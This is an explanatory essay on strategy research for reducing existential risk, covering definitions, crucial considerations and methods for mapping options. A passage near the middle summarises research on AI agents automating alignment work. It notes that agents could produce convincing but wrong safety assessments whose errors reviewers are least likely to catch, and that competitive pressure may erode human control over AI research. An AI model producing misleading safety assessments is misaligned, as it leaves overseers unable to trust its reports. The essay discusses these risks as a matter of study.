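# Strategy research in existential risk reduction: what it covers and why more of it may be needed

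## What strategy research is and where the idea came from

Strategy research is high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal. The definition comes from a 2019 article that Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson wrote for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation. They applied it mainly to reducing existential risk, which is roughly the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future.

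Suppose a foundation has a fixed sum to spend on reducing existential risk and must divide it among work on pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. Specialists in each subject can help, but none of them can decide the split from their own field alone. The foundation needs a rough estimate of how likely each danger is to end in an existential catastrophe, and how soon. It also needs to know what more funding would achieve, because another million dollars may do little about even the greatest danger if nobody knows how to spend it well. The dangers also interact. A nuclear war, for example, could wreck the institutions that would otherwise contain a pandemic. Even with decent estimates of all this, the foundation would still have to turn them into a plan.

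Rozendal and colleagues use nearly the same example, dividing resources between existential risks according to how large and how near each one is. Modeling how size and timing should affect the split is strategy research in the strictest sense. The sizes and dates themselves are facts about the world that serve as inputs to the model. In a footnote, they favor a "broad" definition of strategy research, which also covers establishing such facts when a strategy depends on them. Under that definition, someone who estimates the odds of nuclear war for the foundation is doing strategy research, whereas a "narrow" definition would include only the person who builds the plan. They concede that the concept is imprecise, so any count of how much strategy research exists will depend heavily on which definition the counter uses.

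The standard definition of *existential risk*, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, is a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade, for example, would not qualify in Bostrom's view, since humanity could eventually recover from either. By the same test, a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people and then passed would not be an existential catastrophe, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be, even if the population stayed the same. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of extinction risk, accordingly counts irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias as existential risks alongside extinction. It adds that the related term "global catastrophic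 risk" has no single crisp definition.

*Strategic uncertainty* means not knowing which actions are valuable, insignificant or harmful in expectation (averaging over the possible results, weighted by their probability). The foundation might pay for experts to brief government ministers about engineered pandemics. The briefings could lead to better preparation, but if they were given badly or by the wrong people, they could make governments take the subject less seriously. If the foundation cannot tell which is more likely, it is strategically uncertain, even if its staff know a lot about virology.

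*Strategic clarity*, the opposite state, means knowing who the relevant actors are, what actions are available, what those actions would probably lead to, and how to rank the resulting plans. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of news about an improved method of gene writing. Someone with a good strategic picture can work out which risks the method affects, what might follow, and how best to react, while someone without one won't know what to do differently. Nobody has full clarity about existential risk. Rozendal and colleagues treat it as an ideal and measure the field's uncertainty by how far the field is from it.

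A *crucial consideration* is an idea or fact that, if taken into account, would radically change the value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. The stock example comes from *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom 2014), a talk given at an effective altruism conference in Oxford. A hiker with a map and compass is working out the exact heading and how much water to pour away to lighten the load. Then the hiker notices that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere. All the calculations that relied on the needle are now worthless, and doing them more carefully would not have helped.

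### From crucial considerations to a research programme

People were doing this kind of work well before it had a name. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 as a group of philosophers, scientists and mathematicians who would study large questions about humanity's prospects. In its first progress report, in April 2006, the institute promised to concentrate on questions that were open to analysis and where new insights would most improve humanity's ability to navigate its future. The institute came to call much of this work "macrostrategy", but the term emerged only in its later years, according to Sandberg (2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*.

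Anders Sandberg, a long-standing member of the institute, traces the thread back to a paper that Bostrom published in 2003 under the title *Astronomical Waste*. Its argument starts from a utilitarian premise, that what matters is the total amount of value over all time. The universe contains an enormous quantity of resources that could support valuable lives, and while humanity stays on Earth they go unused. That seems to be a reason to hurry: develop the technology and expand into space as fast as possible. But a catastrophe that destroyed humanity first would forfeit all of those resources, whereas a delay forfeits comparatively little. So the same premise that seemed to favour speed turns out to favour safety. This is a crucial consideration in just the sense of the 2014 talk, for readers who accept the premise. (Many people don't.)

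The talk itself gave a less comfortable picture, because new considerations kept reversing the conclusion. Bostrom called a series of crucial considerations that point in alternating directions a "deliberation ladder". One of his ladders concerns public funding for nanotechnology. It starts in favour of funding, because the technology could transform medicine and clean energy, then turns against it, because the technology could also yield new weapons of mass destruction. But if nanotechnology is possible at all, somebody will build it sooner or later, and it is better that responsible people get there first, which favours funding. Yet the responsible people are already ahead, and extra money would only shorten the time left to prepare, which counts against it. However, serious preparation will start only once a large project is under way, and a project that starts early will take longer to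 finish, so funding should begin immediately (a step Bostrom credits to Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*). But superintelligent AI, if it came first, could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not do the same for the dangers of AI, which is a reason to oppose the funding. Open opposition, though, would antagonise scientists whose cooperation matters for other things, so it is better to stay friendly and try to influence the details.

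That is six changes of mind, and Bostrom saw no clear reason to expect the sixth to be the last. He thought the problem was that someone trying to benefit the whole long-term future has almost none of the feedback that people pursuing ordinary personal goals get from the experience of billions of others.

He responded by postponing the question of how much good an action does and first asking about its sign, meaning whether we want more or less of something. He offered some tentative answers. International peace and cooperation looked good, and faster progress in synthetic biology looked bad. He found the sign of economic growth very hard to tell. Preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes looked good to him, but he was not confident of that, since a limited disaster might prompt the world to build safeguards that later stop a much larger one. This matters for the foundation with money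 for pandemics. Most outbreaks it could prevent would fall far short of extinction. Preventing them is obviously worthwhile for the people they would have killed, but how much it affects existential risk, and in principle even whether it raises or lowers it, is a separate question.

Bostrom said he had no crisp answer to this predicament, but his suggestions included avoiding hasty action, particularly if it is irrevocable, and investing in more analysis to find the considerations still missing. His other suggestions were less favorable to research. He advised people to shift their estimates less than each new argument seems to warrant, because new arguments turn up so often, and to give more weight to near-term objectives if their view of the big picture doesn't settle. So the ladder supports more research only if research will eventually reach a stable rung, and the case is much weaker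 if research only adds rungs.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, makes the positive case more firmly. In a passage that later advocates quote, he writes that against a background of perplexity, strategic analysis "stands out as being of particularly high expected value", because for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign". According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's page-by-page summary of the last chapter, Bostrom was looking for projects that would be good across many scenarios and moral views and where extra effort would make a real difference. He chose strategic analysis, an important form of which is the search for crucial considerations, and capacity building, such as developing a well-informed network of donors.

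The passage is about AI. Rozendal and colleagues say they believe it holds for existential risks in general, but they do not argue the case for each risk. One could accept that in 2014 nobody knew the sign of the main parameters in AI and still doubt that the same is true of nuclear war, which governments and scholars have studied since 1945.

By April 2016 the newer word was in public use. In a talk at the Bank of England, Bostrom (2016), in *Macrostrategy*, took up the difficulties that face anyone who tries to maximise the expected long-term value of present actions, among them existential risk, technological transformation and the limits of prediction. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page shows how far the subject stretched: risk assessment and future technology, but also population ethics, game theory and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has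 found any sign of alien civilisations. (The link is less odd than it looks. If civilisations like ours usually destroy themselves early, an empty sky is one of the things we would expect to see.)

In a 2017 post, Carrick Flynn, who managed the institute's AI strategy programme, defined AI strategy research as work on how people can get safely and well through the arrival of advanced AI, including the political, economic, military and ethical sides of it. He thought that most work on concrete policy had to wait until researchers had disentangled the basic questions. Flynn has since marked the post as no longer endorsed, so it is better evidence of what people in the field thought in 2017 than of what he thinks now. The 2019 article cites him, together with *Superintelligence*, to show that others shared its view of how uncertain the field was. It added a definition that applies to any high-level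 goal and an explicit case for putting more people and money into strategy research.

### Overlapping names

Several other labels overlap with strategy research. They are easiest to tell apart by the question each kind of research tries to answer.

| Name | Main question | Relation to strategy research |
|---|---|---|
| Macrostrategy | How do present actions affect humanity's long-term future, and which crucial considerations matter most? | Overlaps with its most general questions |
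| Cause prioritisation | Which problems should get resources first? | Overlaps where the choice lies within one cause |
| Global priorities research | Often the same question, sometimes with more weight on its foundations in philosophy and economics | Overlaps in part; some of it is ethics |
| AI strategy | How can humanity best handle the arrival of advanced AI? | Strategy research on a single risk |
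| Charity evaluation | Which organisations should a donor support? | Relies on strategic views but is mostly more specific |

Rozendal and colleagues report that people use "cause prioritisation" and "global priorities research" interchangeably, for comparisons both between causes and within them. The boundaries between causes are also a matter of choice. The 2019 article treats existential risk reduction as a single cause, so the foundation's choice between pandemics, nuclear war and AI falls within a cause and counts as strategy. Someone who regards those as separate causes would call the same choice prioritisation between causes.

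Rozendal and colleagues draw a similar distinction within charity evaluation. They count the evaluator GiveWell's work on which kinds of programme deserve priority as strategy research for the goal of helping people alive today, but not its assessments of particular charities.

The *Macrostrategy* topic page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, places macrostrategy close to the "foundational" part of global priorities research and at a higher level of abstraction than most cause prioritisation. An example is the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology civilisations will almost certainly be devastated unless they achieve the right kind of global coordination. The institute used the label more loosely than its definitions suggest. It applied the label to a paper on the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many people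 can each take a risky step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to take it. Rozendal and colleagues note that the curse is a strategic point that applies to several risks and doesn't look like a crucial consideration.

Writers still use different names for this work. Bostrom kept "macrostrategy" after the institute closed in 2024, and his biography in *Media resources and contact information* lists him as founder and director of research of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. But *Macrostrategy research*, a 2026 review from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that there is still "no single agreed term" and that many groups doing the work do not use the word. The review defines the work broadly, to include discovering neglected problems, ranking known ones, and asking which moral theories should decide whether the future is going well. The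 2019 article puts that last question under ethics, outside strategy research. The review also favours work about AI, whereas the 2019 definition is neutral between risks. So before counting a success that 80,000 Hours credits to macrostrategy in favour of strategy research, readers need to check what sort of work produced it.

### The claim of 2019

The article by Rozendal and colleagues also explained why Convergence existed, so they were arguing for the kind of work they intended to do. That does not count against their argument. They argue that people who work on existential risk roughly agree on their goal but do not know which actions serve it, which make no difference and which do harm. Research that reduced this uncertainty could therefore be very valuable, as it was when people first realised that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. Acting first and learning from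 the results is a worse option than usual, because mistakes may be hard to reverse, while research is further from implementation and leaves more chances to correct an error. The field is also immature, so extra effort achieves most at the highest level where new information could still change the conclusions. They think that level is now strategy. They conclude that strategy research should for now have priority over other research on existential risk, provided that researchers can find the answers at a reasonable cost and in time to use them, and that some resources should still go to more specific research and to action.

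## How it differs from ethics, tactics and technical research

Rozendal and colleagues sort research by how directly it bears on action. Values research, which is roughly ethics, comes first and produces a goal. Strategy research turns the goal into a plan, tactics research works out how to carry out one part of the plan, and implementation is the action itself. They drew on the same kind of goal hierarchy as *The Values-to-Actions Decision Chain*, a guide for members of the effective altruism movement that treats "doing the most good" as a series of decisions running from the abstract to the concrete. They call research "low-level" when it is close to action, regardless of its quality or importance.

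### A pandemic question at each level

Take the foundation with a fixed sum to spend, and suppose its staff want to know what to do about engineered pandemics.

Before they study viruses, the staff have to know what they are trying to achieve. If they care mainly about people alive today, engineered pandemics must compete for money with malaria and tuberculosis, which kill people every year. If they also give great weight to everyone who might live in the future, an outbreak that ended humanity would be far worse than one that killed most people, and even a small chance of it may deserve a lot of money. They can't choose between these views by studying virology. The output of values research is a high-level goal, such as minimising existential risk. Rozendal and colleagues mention minimising the suffering of farm animals as a goal that people with other values might reach. The staff can share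 a goal without agreeing about everything in ethics. For example, someone who cares only about the present generation still doesn't want it to die out.

Strategy research starts from that goal and from estimates of how likely and how near the various dangers are, and it produces a set of narrower goals that fit together into a plan. Suppose the staff weigh pandemics against nuclear war and AI, and decide to spend a third of their money on pandemics. They could try to make dangerous pathogens harder to produce, to notice outbreaks sooner or to respond faster. They decide that their main goal is to have a vaccine ready within a few months of the first case. Researchers reach such a plan by mapping the options, combining them into strategies, modelling the effects and comparing the results.

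Tactics research looks for ways to carry out a plan. To get a vaccine ready that quickly, the foundation could pay for a vaccine platform, a reusable method of making vaccines in which developers change only the part specific to the pathogen. It could also pay manufacturers to keep spare capacity, or help regulators agree in advance on how they would test a vaccine in an emergency. Tactics researchers would need to find out which of these would work and who would have to cooperate. In an AI example from Rozendal and colleagues, a plan includes reducing the competitive pressure around human-level AI, and a tactics researcher might look for ways to build trust between the American and Chinese governments. Tactical findings are specific enough to act on, but they apply more narrowly. A finding about spare vaccine capacity matters to one of the foundation's programmes, while the choice of goal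 affects all of them.

After that, people sign the contracts, build the factory and run the trials. Rozendal and colleagues call this last stage "implementation" and use the term for a wide range of actions, including lobbying, building research capacity and doing more research.

A foundation that went straight from its goal to action would still have a strategy, because its staff would have some idea of what leads to what, but nobody would have examined it. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of someone who assumes that when something seems important, they should persuade influential people of it. A foundation that worked this way would start briefing ministers about pandemics at once. Rozendal and colleagues argue that unstated assumptions like this are often wrong in a new field, because people have given them little thought and have had no feedback on them. That is plausible, but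 they support it with general considerations and don't give a case where it happened.

They also admit that the boundary between strategy and tactics is gradual. Deciding whether to favour vaccines over early detection, for instance, could reasonably count as either.

### Informing and improvement research

Rozendal and colleagues compare the levels to a spine, which gives a body structure but is not the whole body. They add two classes of research that can support any level.

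*Informing research* is about what the world is like. The foundation might need to know how often pathogens escape from laboratories, or how long a factory takes to switch from one vaccine to another. Much ordinary science counts as informing research, even if nobody did it with existential risk in mind. The questions can be fairly narrow. For example, how the performance of language models changes as developers make them larger affects how soon very capable systems might arrive, and so which plans have time to work.

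*Improvement research* makes other research better by finding overlooked considerations, improving methods or borrowing useful models from other fields. For the foundation, this could mean a better way to estimate the probability of a kind of disaster that has never happened. Ethics has improvement research too, such as work on how far moral philosophers should rely on intuition.

One project can belong to several classes at once. Rozendal and colleagues mention research on how to build prudent national AI policies, which is tactical for the people making policy and may also inform high-level strategy. Under their broad definition of strategy research, a project's class also depends on its purpose. The same estimate of how often pathogens escape counts as strategy research if a foundation needs it to divide its budget, but is closer to tactics if a regulator wants it for writing laboratory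 rules. So one often can't classify research without knowing its purpose. The narrow definition, limited to building the plan, avoids this problem but leaves out much of the work that a good strategy requires.

Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, divides AI strategy into four clusters rather than levels, in a draft quoted in Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). He explains them by analogy with building a city. The "technical landscape" covers things like the price and strength of steel. Politics concerns the conflicting motives of developers, residents and businesses. Governance concerns the laws and norms that would make for the best city, and policy concerns the actual measures to adopt. Dafoe expected most work in one cluster to draw on the others. His scheme puts knowledge of the technology inside strategy, whereas Rozendal and colleagues would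 treat it as an input to strategy.

Flynn's terms were strategy research and policy implementation. Jade Leung, who commented on his draft, pointed out that these left out the research that is done on which policies would best realise a strategy, before anyone tries to enact them. The tactics level of 2019 roughly fills that gap. One could divide the lower end further, since putting a plan into wording a government could adopt, campaigning for it and administering it are different jobs. The details matter because a single loophole may make a regulation useless.

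### Strategy compared with technical research

Technical research builds or tests a specific tool or method, such as a vaccine platform or a way of training AI systems. The 2019 model has no level for it. The levels describe what research is for, so where technical research falls depends on its purpose, much as with the estimate of laboratory escapes. A virologist who compares designs to see which could deliver a vaccine in time is doing something close to tactics research. Once the foundation has chosen a design and pays her to develop it, her work is implementation. If she measures how quickly an existing platform adapts to a new virus, and the foundation uses the result to set its budget, she is doing informing research. Most technical research is near the action end of the model.

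The contrast is easiest to see by comparing the question of how to develop a vaccine platform with the question of how much to spend on vaccines.

| | Developing a vaccine platform | Deciding how much to spend on vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the question | How can we make this work? | Is this worth doing, and how much of it? |
| Methods | Laboratory experiments, animal studies, clinical trials | Modelling, forecasting, historical cases, analysis of concepts |
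| Feedback | Frequent, from each experiment or trial | Slow, and sometimes none |
| Test of success | The vaccine protects people | The money does more good than it would have done elsewhere |
| Skills | Deep training in one discipline | Judgement across several disciplines and on ill-defined questions |
| Users | Vaccine developers and manufacturers | Funders, governments, founders of organisations |
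| Typical failure | The platform does not work, or works only in the laboratory | The plan aims at the wrong thing and nobody notices |

Similarly, in AI, a technical researcher might look for a training method that makes a model less deceptive, and could check each attempt by testing the model before and after. A strategist might ask how much safety research people should leave to AI systems. No single test can answer that question, although tests can supply some of the numbers needed for an answer.

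Probably the most important difference is that strategy research gets less feedback on whether it was right. If a foundation spends heavily on pandemics and thirty years pass without a catastrophe, the money may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. To judge the plan, the staff would have to know what would have happened if they had spent the money differently, and nobody can observe that. Strategists can look at substitutes, such as whether their forecasts came true or whether a funder changed its mind after reading their work, but a funder can change its mind for the worse. Strategy research on AI is harder still because, as 80,000 Hours points out, researchers are often theorising about systems and political situations that don't exist yet.

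These differences affect who can do the work. 80,000 Hours looks for people who have a sense of which questions matter, write well, and can keep working on hard problems with few experienced colleagues to ask. It considers quantitative and forecasting skills helpful but not always essential. It suggests trying technical safety or governance research before applying for jobs in macrostrategy, because those fields have more concrete topics and better feedback.

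Flynn described the aptitude for "disentanglement research", in which people sort out the questions of a field whose concepts and methods are still unclear, as rare and not reliably linked to other talents. He said he had tried it himself and failed. He found good work of this kind easy to recognise once done, but thought past success was the only decent predictor of who would do it well. This is one recruiter's impression, from a post he no longer endorses. But if it is even partly right, the foundation can't hire strategists largely on qualifications, as it would virologists.

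The people who use the research also differ. A technical safety researcher at an AI company may have a direct say in how the company builds its systems, and a governance researcher is likely to have more contact with policymakers than a macrostrategy researcher does. According to 80,000 Hours, strategic ideas can instead reach decision makers through grantmakers, non-profit founders and people who recruit for the field.

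Technical research and strategy research typically fail in roughly opposite ways. A vaccine platform can pass every trial and still be a poor use of money if a cheaper system for spotting outbreaks would have protected more people. A strategist, on the other hand, can set aside a large budget for a platform that nobody can build.

Technical work is not always easy to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" tasks, for which experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" tasks, for which they may not. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, while judging what a research paper implies is fuzzy. The paper argues that alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, contains many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement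 is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes a disaster, so they study stand-ins such as honesty tests and must judge how much these reveal. One of the fuzzy tasks the paper lists is dividing resources between research directions, which is a small-scale strategic problem.

Bowkis and colleagues think most sciences can recover from flawed judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light, but physicists abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. This kind of correction works well where people can test hypotheses easily, less well in fields like psychology, and perhaps not at all where the first serious mistake is a catastrophe. Alignment research, though much of it is clearly technical, shares this last problem with existential risk strategy.

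### Ideas that travel upwards

In the simplest reading of the 2019 model, results pass down from values to action. Max Daniel, a researcher who commented under the article, thought this was its weak point. He believed results should move in both directions between the levels, and he was pessimistic about strategy research that doesn't draw on tactics and on data about the world. The article said that lower-level findings might raise new questions higher up and that trying some tactics research might reduce strategic uncertainty, but Daniel would have given these points much more prominence. He also doubted how much useful strategy research remained to be done.

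Rozendal and colleagues largely conceded. Kristoffersson agreed that the picture of a spine leaves out important dynamics, and that nobody can do useful strategy research entirely without tactics and data. Rozendal explained that they had drawn the process as one-way for clarity, but that it was "definitely very iterative". The definitions still hold, since one can still tell a question about plans from a question about carrying them out. But the foundation could not finish its strategy before paying for tactical work. If its staff discovered that no manufacturer would keep spare capacity at a price the foundation could afford, the goal of a vaccine within months might be out of reach, and the money should perhaps go to early detection. They could hardly learn this without talking to manufacturers. Kristoffersson replied that choosing which tactics research to do and which data to gather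 is itself a strategic question. That seems right, but it means strategy has to be revised repeatedly.

A recent technical result shows the same movement in AI. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether its language models could help to align themselves. The answer matters to anyone with a safety budget because it affects how much human researchers should do and what they should work on. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a measurable part of this question in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

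They chose ten ways in which models misbehave, among them deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying harmful requests in disguise. On each, five AI agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour and received a score, which the other agents could see. For each benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) *b*, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

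$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. An agent that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents had to improve on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general abilities. They also hid one benchmark from the agents for each kind of failure, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks.

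Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it.

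Another of their findings is more useful for strategy. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. The human choice of starting point added nothing they could detect, but human ideas may still have value, since the agents in both sets had access to the same published literature. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

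Someone who had planned to pay people to devise fixes for well-understood failures now has a reason to reconsider. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find. This would shift human effort towards deciding what to measure. The strategic question is now less whether AI systems can do useful safety research at all than how much of safety research anyone can score, and an experiment on ten failures that already have benchmarks can't settle that. The paper's title includes the qualifier "well-characterized", which matters for strategy but is missing from the title on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with no score to improve.

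Bowkis and colleagues had warned in May about automating work that is hard to score. They argue that even agents with no intention of sabotage could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. If developers train agents to win human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and agents trained the same way are likely to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and describe work on measurable failures as comparatively safe to automate, so the papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Together, they support letting agents search for fixes well before letting them judge whether a system is safe.

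AI companies are already delegating in roughly that order. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the delegation of AI research into carrying out work, reviewing it and making decisions. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, while people at the leading companies still set the higher-level direction and made the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to erode this human control, because once agents do most of the work, waiting for people slows a company down. Companies face the same pressure whether or not anyone has found a way to check the agents' judgement.

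## Mapping the options, consequences and open questions

In 2020 Convergence Analysis divided strategy research into four components. Researchers *map the space* by listing the actions people could take and their possible consequences. They *construct strategies* by deciding which actions to combine and in what order. They *model causality* by working out what each strategy would probably bring about. Then they *prioritise* by comparing the strategies and choosing between them. The order is only a rough guide, because someone modelling a strategy may notice an unlisted consequence and have to return to mapping.

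One of the writers expected readers to find all this fairly obvious, but argued that people often follow sensible steps without being aware of them, and that naming the steps helps them think and talk about what they are doing. That is reasonable, though the only evidence that the framework works is the writers' own report that it made their thinking clearer.

Mapping comes first because people cannot compare options they have not thought of. If a planner never thinks of talking to national security officials, their plans will omit that option, however carefully they model the others. Even a planner who considers such talks may overlook how they could backfire, and will then overrate the plan.

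### Listing options and consequences

Convergence Analysis recommends that researchers first list what people in the field already do or intend to do, and then borrow options from similar fields. After that, researchers look for hybrids that keep the advantages of two options without their drawbacks, exaggerate parts of existing options to create new ones, and search for options that are totally different.

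Suppose the foundation's staff try this on engineered pandemics. Their list would include the vaccine research and disease surveillance that governments and charities already pay for, and the checks for dangerous sequences that many synthetic DNA companies run on their orders. Nuclear weapons are an obvious similar field. Inspectors visit sites that handle nuclear material, and mass movements have pressed governments for arms control. Together, these suggest a public campaign for tighter oversight of dangerous research, such as experiments that make a pathogen more contagious. Many countries keep emergency reserves of oil or grain, which suggests a stockpile of protective equipment.

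The staff might look for an option between two others. A public campaign could antagonise scientists, while private talks with them could end in promises that nobody enforces. A hybrid would be for research funders to agree on safety rules with scientists and make grants conditional on them. The staff might also look beyond an existing option, starting from the few weeks' supply of masks that a hospital keeps and imagining a reusable respirator for every worker who keeps food, water and electricity flowing. A stockpile that large would serve a different purpose, since it might keep a country running through an outbreak that doctors can't yet treat. To find an option at right angles to all of these, they could ask what the existing ones have in common. Each deals with the pathogen, the people who study it or the people who might catch it, but none deals with the buildings where people breathe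 each other's air.

The staff then repeat these steps for consequences. They would ask what earlier campaigns of this kind, and campaigns on other technologies, led to. They might also look beyond the familiar effects and ask what would happen if the campaign succeeded too well and the new rules delayed vaccine research. The result might be a short list like this one.

| Option | How the staff found it | What it might achieve | What might go wrong |
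|---|---|---|---|
| Public campaign for tighter oversight of dangerous research | Borrowed from nuclear arms control | Fewer risky experiments and safer laboratories | Scientists turn hostile, or the work moves to countries with weaker rules |
| Stockpile of protective equipment | Borrowed from oil and grain reserves, then enlarged | Essential workers can keep working during an outbreak | The equipment decays, or officials feel safe and neglect prevention |
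| Grants conditional on safety rules | Between a campaign and private talks | Safer laboratories without a public quarrel | The rules miss anyone who does not need a grant |
| Vaccine platform | Already under way | A vaccine within months | The outbreak does most of its damage before the vaccine arrives |
| Cleaner air in buildings | At right angles to the rest | Less spread of any airborne disease, known or unknown | The cost is so high that few owners pay it |

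The list does not show which option is best, or even that all of them are worth having. It is also hard to know when to stop adding to it. One sign is that another search produces only variations on options already listed. But people with similar training may reach that point while many options are still missing.

### When the answer keeps reversing

Most consequences added to a map make an option look slightly better or worse, but a crucial consideration can reverse a recommendation, and another can reverse it again. Bostrom illustrated this in his 2014 talk with the nanotechnology ladder and the more everyday question of whether to vote in a national election.

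A citizen begins with the obvious reason to vote, which is to put the better candidate in office. But one vote is extremely unlikely to change the result, so the citizen should do something more useful with the time. On the other hand, the winner's decisions will affect millions of people. Suppose that the chance of casting the decisive vote is one in 5 million, and that the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 50 million people (Bostrom gave no figures beyond a chance of "one in several million"). The expected benefit of voting is then

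$$\frac{1}{5{,}000{,}000}\times 50{,}000{,}000\times \$100=\$1{,}000$$

which is easily worth a trip to the polling station.

The next step is that a vote can only matter if the election is close, and in a close election about half of the voters pick the worse candidate. Either the candidates are about equally good and it hardly matters who wins, or voters are such poor judges that one more vote adds almost no information. In both cases, the citizen should stay at home. The citizen answers that they are a much better judge than the typical voter and so should vote after all. But nearly everybody believes that about themselves, and the citizen is as likely as anyone to be mistaken, so the recommendation is again to stay at home. Bostrom went on to consider the value of a clever person's time, the disapproval of friends and the merits of standing up for one's convictions, and the recommendation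 had reversed nine times by the time he stopped.

He told the audience not to argue about the details, but some steps are weaker than others. The argument about close elections assumes that voters want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge who will provide it. If they want different things, a close result is very weak evidence about their judgement. Other steps depend on facts that somebody could look up or estimate, like the chance of casting the decisive vote. So someone who writes a ladder down can strike out the bad steps and turn some of the others into research questions. The foundation's staff could do this for the oversight campaign. For instance, they could partly address the worry that experiments would move abroad by studying what laboratories did when a country tightened its rules in the past.

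That still leaves open how far ahead to trace the consequences. Bostrom compared the problem to chess, where players can't calculate to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and judge the position by rough signs, such as how many pieces they have and whether the king is safe. He wanted similar signs for the long-term future, which he called signposts. People should be able to tell whether an action leads towards a signpost, and they should have strong reasons to believe that this is the right direction. "Maximise expected value" fails as a signpost because it leaves people about as unsure what to do as before. The number of people in the lecture room is easy to count, but it is hard to say whether more would be better. For the foundation, the number of laboratories that pass an independent safety inspection meets both conditions fairly well.

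Bostrom also gave an example of how far this sort of thinking can go without a stopping point. A secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list, which takes almost no effort and saves everybody time. If the list's main effect is to bring advanced AI very slightly closer, and if it would be better for AI to arrive later (as Bostrom guessed), the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation. Hardly anyone would conclude that secretaries should analyse the long-term future before they set up mailing lists. The effect is tiny and could be good or bad, and the analysis would take more effort than it could be worth.

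### Disentangling the questions

The foundation's staff could list options quickly because they already knew roughly what they were looking for. In a newer field, people may not agree on what the questions are. Flynn's disentanglement research is meant to solve this problem. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, he described it as a type of work that, like quantitative research, people could do in any field, and thought AI strategy needed a great deal of it.

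This research starts with large questions that nobody can answer separately. One of Flynn's topics was how open AI researchers should be about their work. The answer depends on whether countries are racing each other, which depends on how much they trust each other, which may depend on how open their researchers are. The research turns such questions into clearer, narrower ones that other people can study with ordinary methods. Flynn expected the answers to give the field a strategic direction and then concrete policy recommendations. A contribution could have a disproportionate effect because it would create work for dozens or hundreds of other people.

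Flynn left it to two colleagues to explain what the product would look like. Jade Leung suggested a conceptual model of one part of the field, setting out its components, its variables and the links between them. She also suggested breaking a possible future down into hypotheses that don't overlap and together cover every case. Ben Garfinkel's example of a question that needs this treatment was how AI development could plausibly go. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as industrial technology did during the industrial revolution, or it might leap from roughly the systems of 2017 to ones that outdo people at nearly everything. He thought something unlike either extreme was more likely. Several writers had defended rival pictures for years and struggled even to convey them to each other, partly because their terms were so vague. With a good classification, researchers could at least say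 that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C.

The same approach works on the foundation's question of how dangerous biological research is. An accident in a well-run laboratory and a deliberate attack have different causes and remedies, so a single figure for "the risk from research" would not help much in choosing between remedies.

Flynn considered the talent rare and trusted only past success as a sign of it, so he wanted people with a record in work that hardly anyone had tried. He urged readers who were unsure of their ability to pick a question and try it, but admitted that his best advice was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". Some readers found this frustrating. One wanted three examples of good disentanglement research and a list of open questions, because newcomers could hardly take up work that nobody had shown them. Another proposed that a proven researcher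 design a short essay test on a deliberately vague question. If Flynn was right that good work is easy to recognise, such a test should be practical and would give people without a track record a way into the field.

Some readers of Flynn's draft thought the work was less central than he did. As Flynn understood it, they disagreed with him about how many well-defined questions were still open and how much simply answering them could achieve. This matters for hiring, because ordinary specialists can answer well-defined questions. Rozendal and colleagues side with Flynn, at least for a field in its early stage. They add that progress in ethics would not remove the difficulty, since people can be sure of their goal and still be confused about how to reach it.

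### A map of questions

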